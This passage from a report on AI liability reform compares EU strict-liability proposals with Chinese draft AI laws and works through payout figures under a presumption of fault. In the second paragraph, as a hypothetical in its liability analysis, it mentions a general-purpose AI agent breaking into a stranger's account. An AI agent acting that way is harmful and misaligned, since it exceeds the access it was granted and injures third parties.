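### Reform in Europe and China

In a 2020 resolution, the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Its draft capped payments at €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses, and required operators to buy insurance. The Commission instead proposed the narrower AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. A 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee by law professor Andrea Bertolini again recommended strict liability for high-risk systems. Neither the resolution nor the study is a bill, since normally only the Commission can propose EU laws. The Commission gave no sign of planning a replacement for the directive when the Parliament debated the subject in October 2026.

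The Texas drilling study gives good support for the insurance requirement, provided insurers can tell careful operators from careless ones. The caps would weaken the incentive to prevent serious accidents. A strict liability rule would help most with losses outside the new product liability directive, such as a job applicant's loss of income after unlawful discrimination by a recruitment system. It would help less with harm caused by agents if it copied the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. If a general-purpose agent broke into a stranger's account, its use might not be on the list, and the victim would then still have to prove fault.

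Chinese scholars have drafted complete AI laws. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, published a model law in 2023 and later revised it. Another group, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft in 2024. Both contain articles on liability, but neither is an official bill. The model law would reduce or remove liability for some developers of free, open-source AI, and the Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions include a similar exemption.

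A future Chinese statute could presume that a developer was at fault unless it proved otherwise, as the law already does for misuse of personal information. This might achieve less than its supporters hope, and making group claims cheaper could do more. In the earlier example of careless financial advice, 1% of users sued and 30% of those proved fault, so the provider paid 150,000 yuan. If a presumption of fault doubled the success rate to 60%, the provider would pay 300,000 yuan, which is still only 0.6% of the harm. If 20% of users sued under the existing rule, it would pay 3 million yuan.
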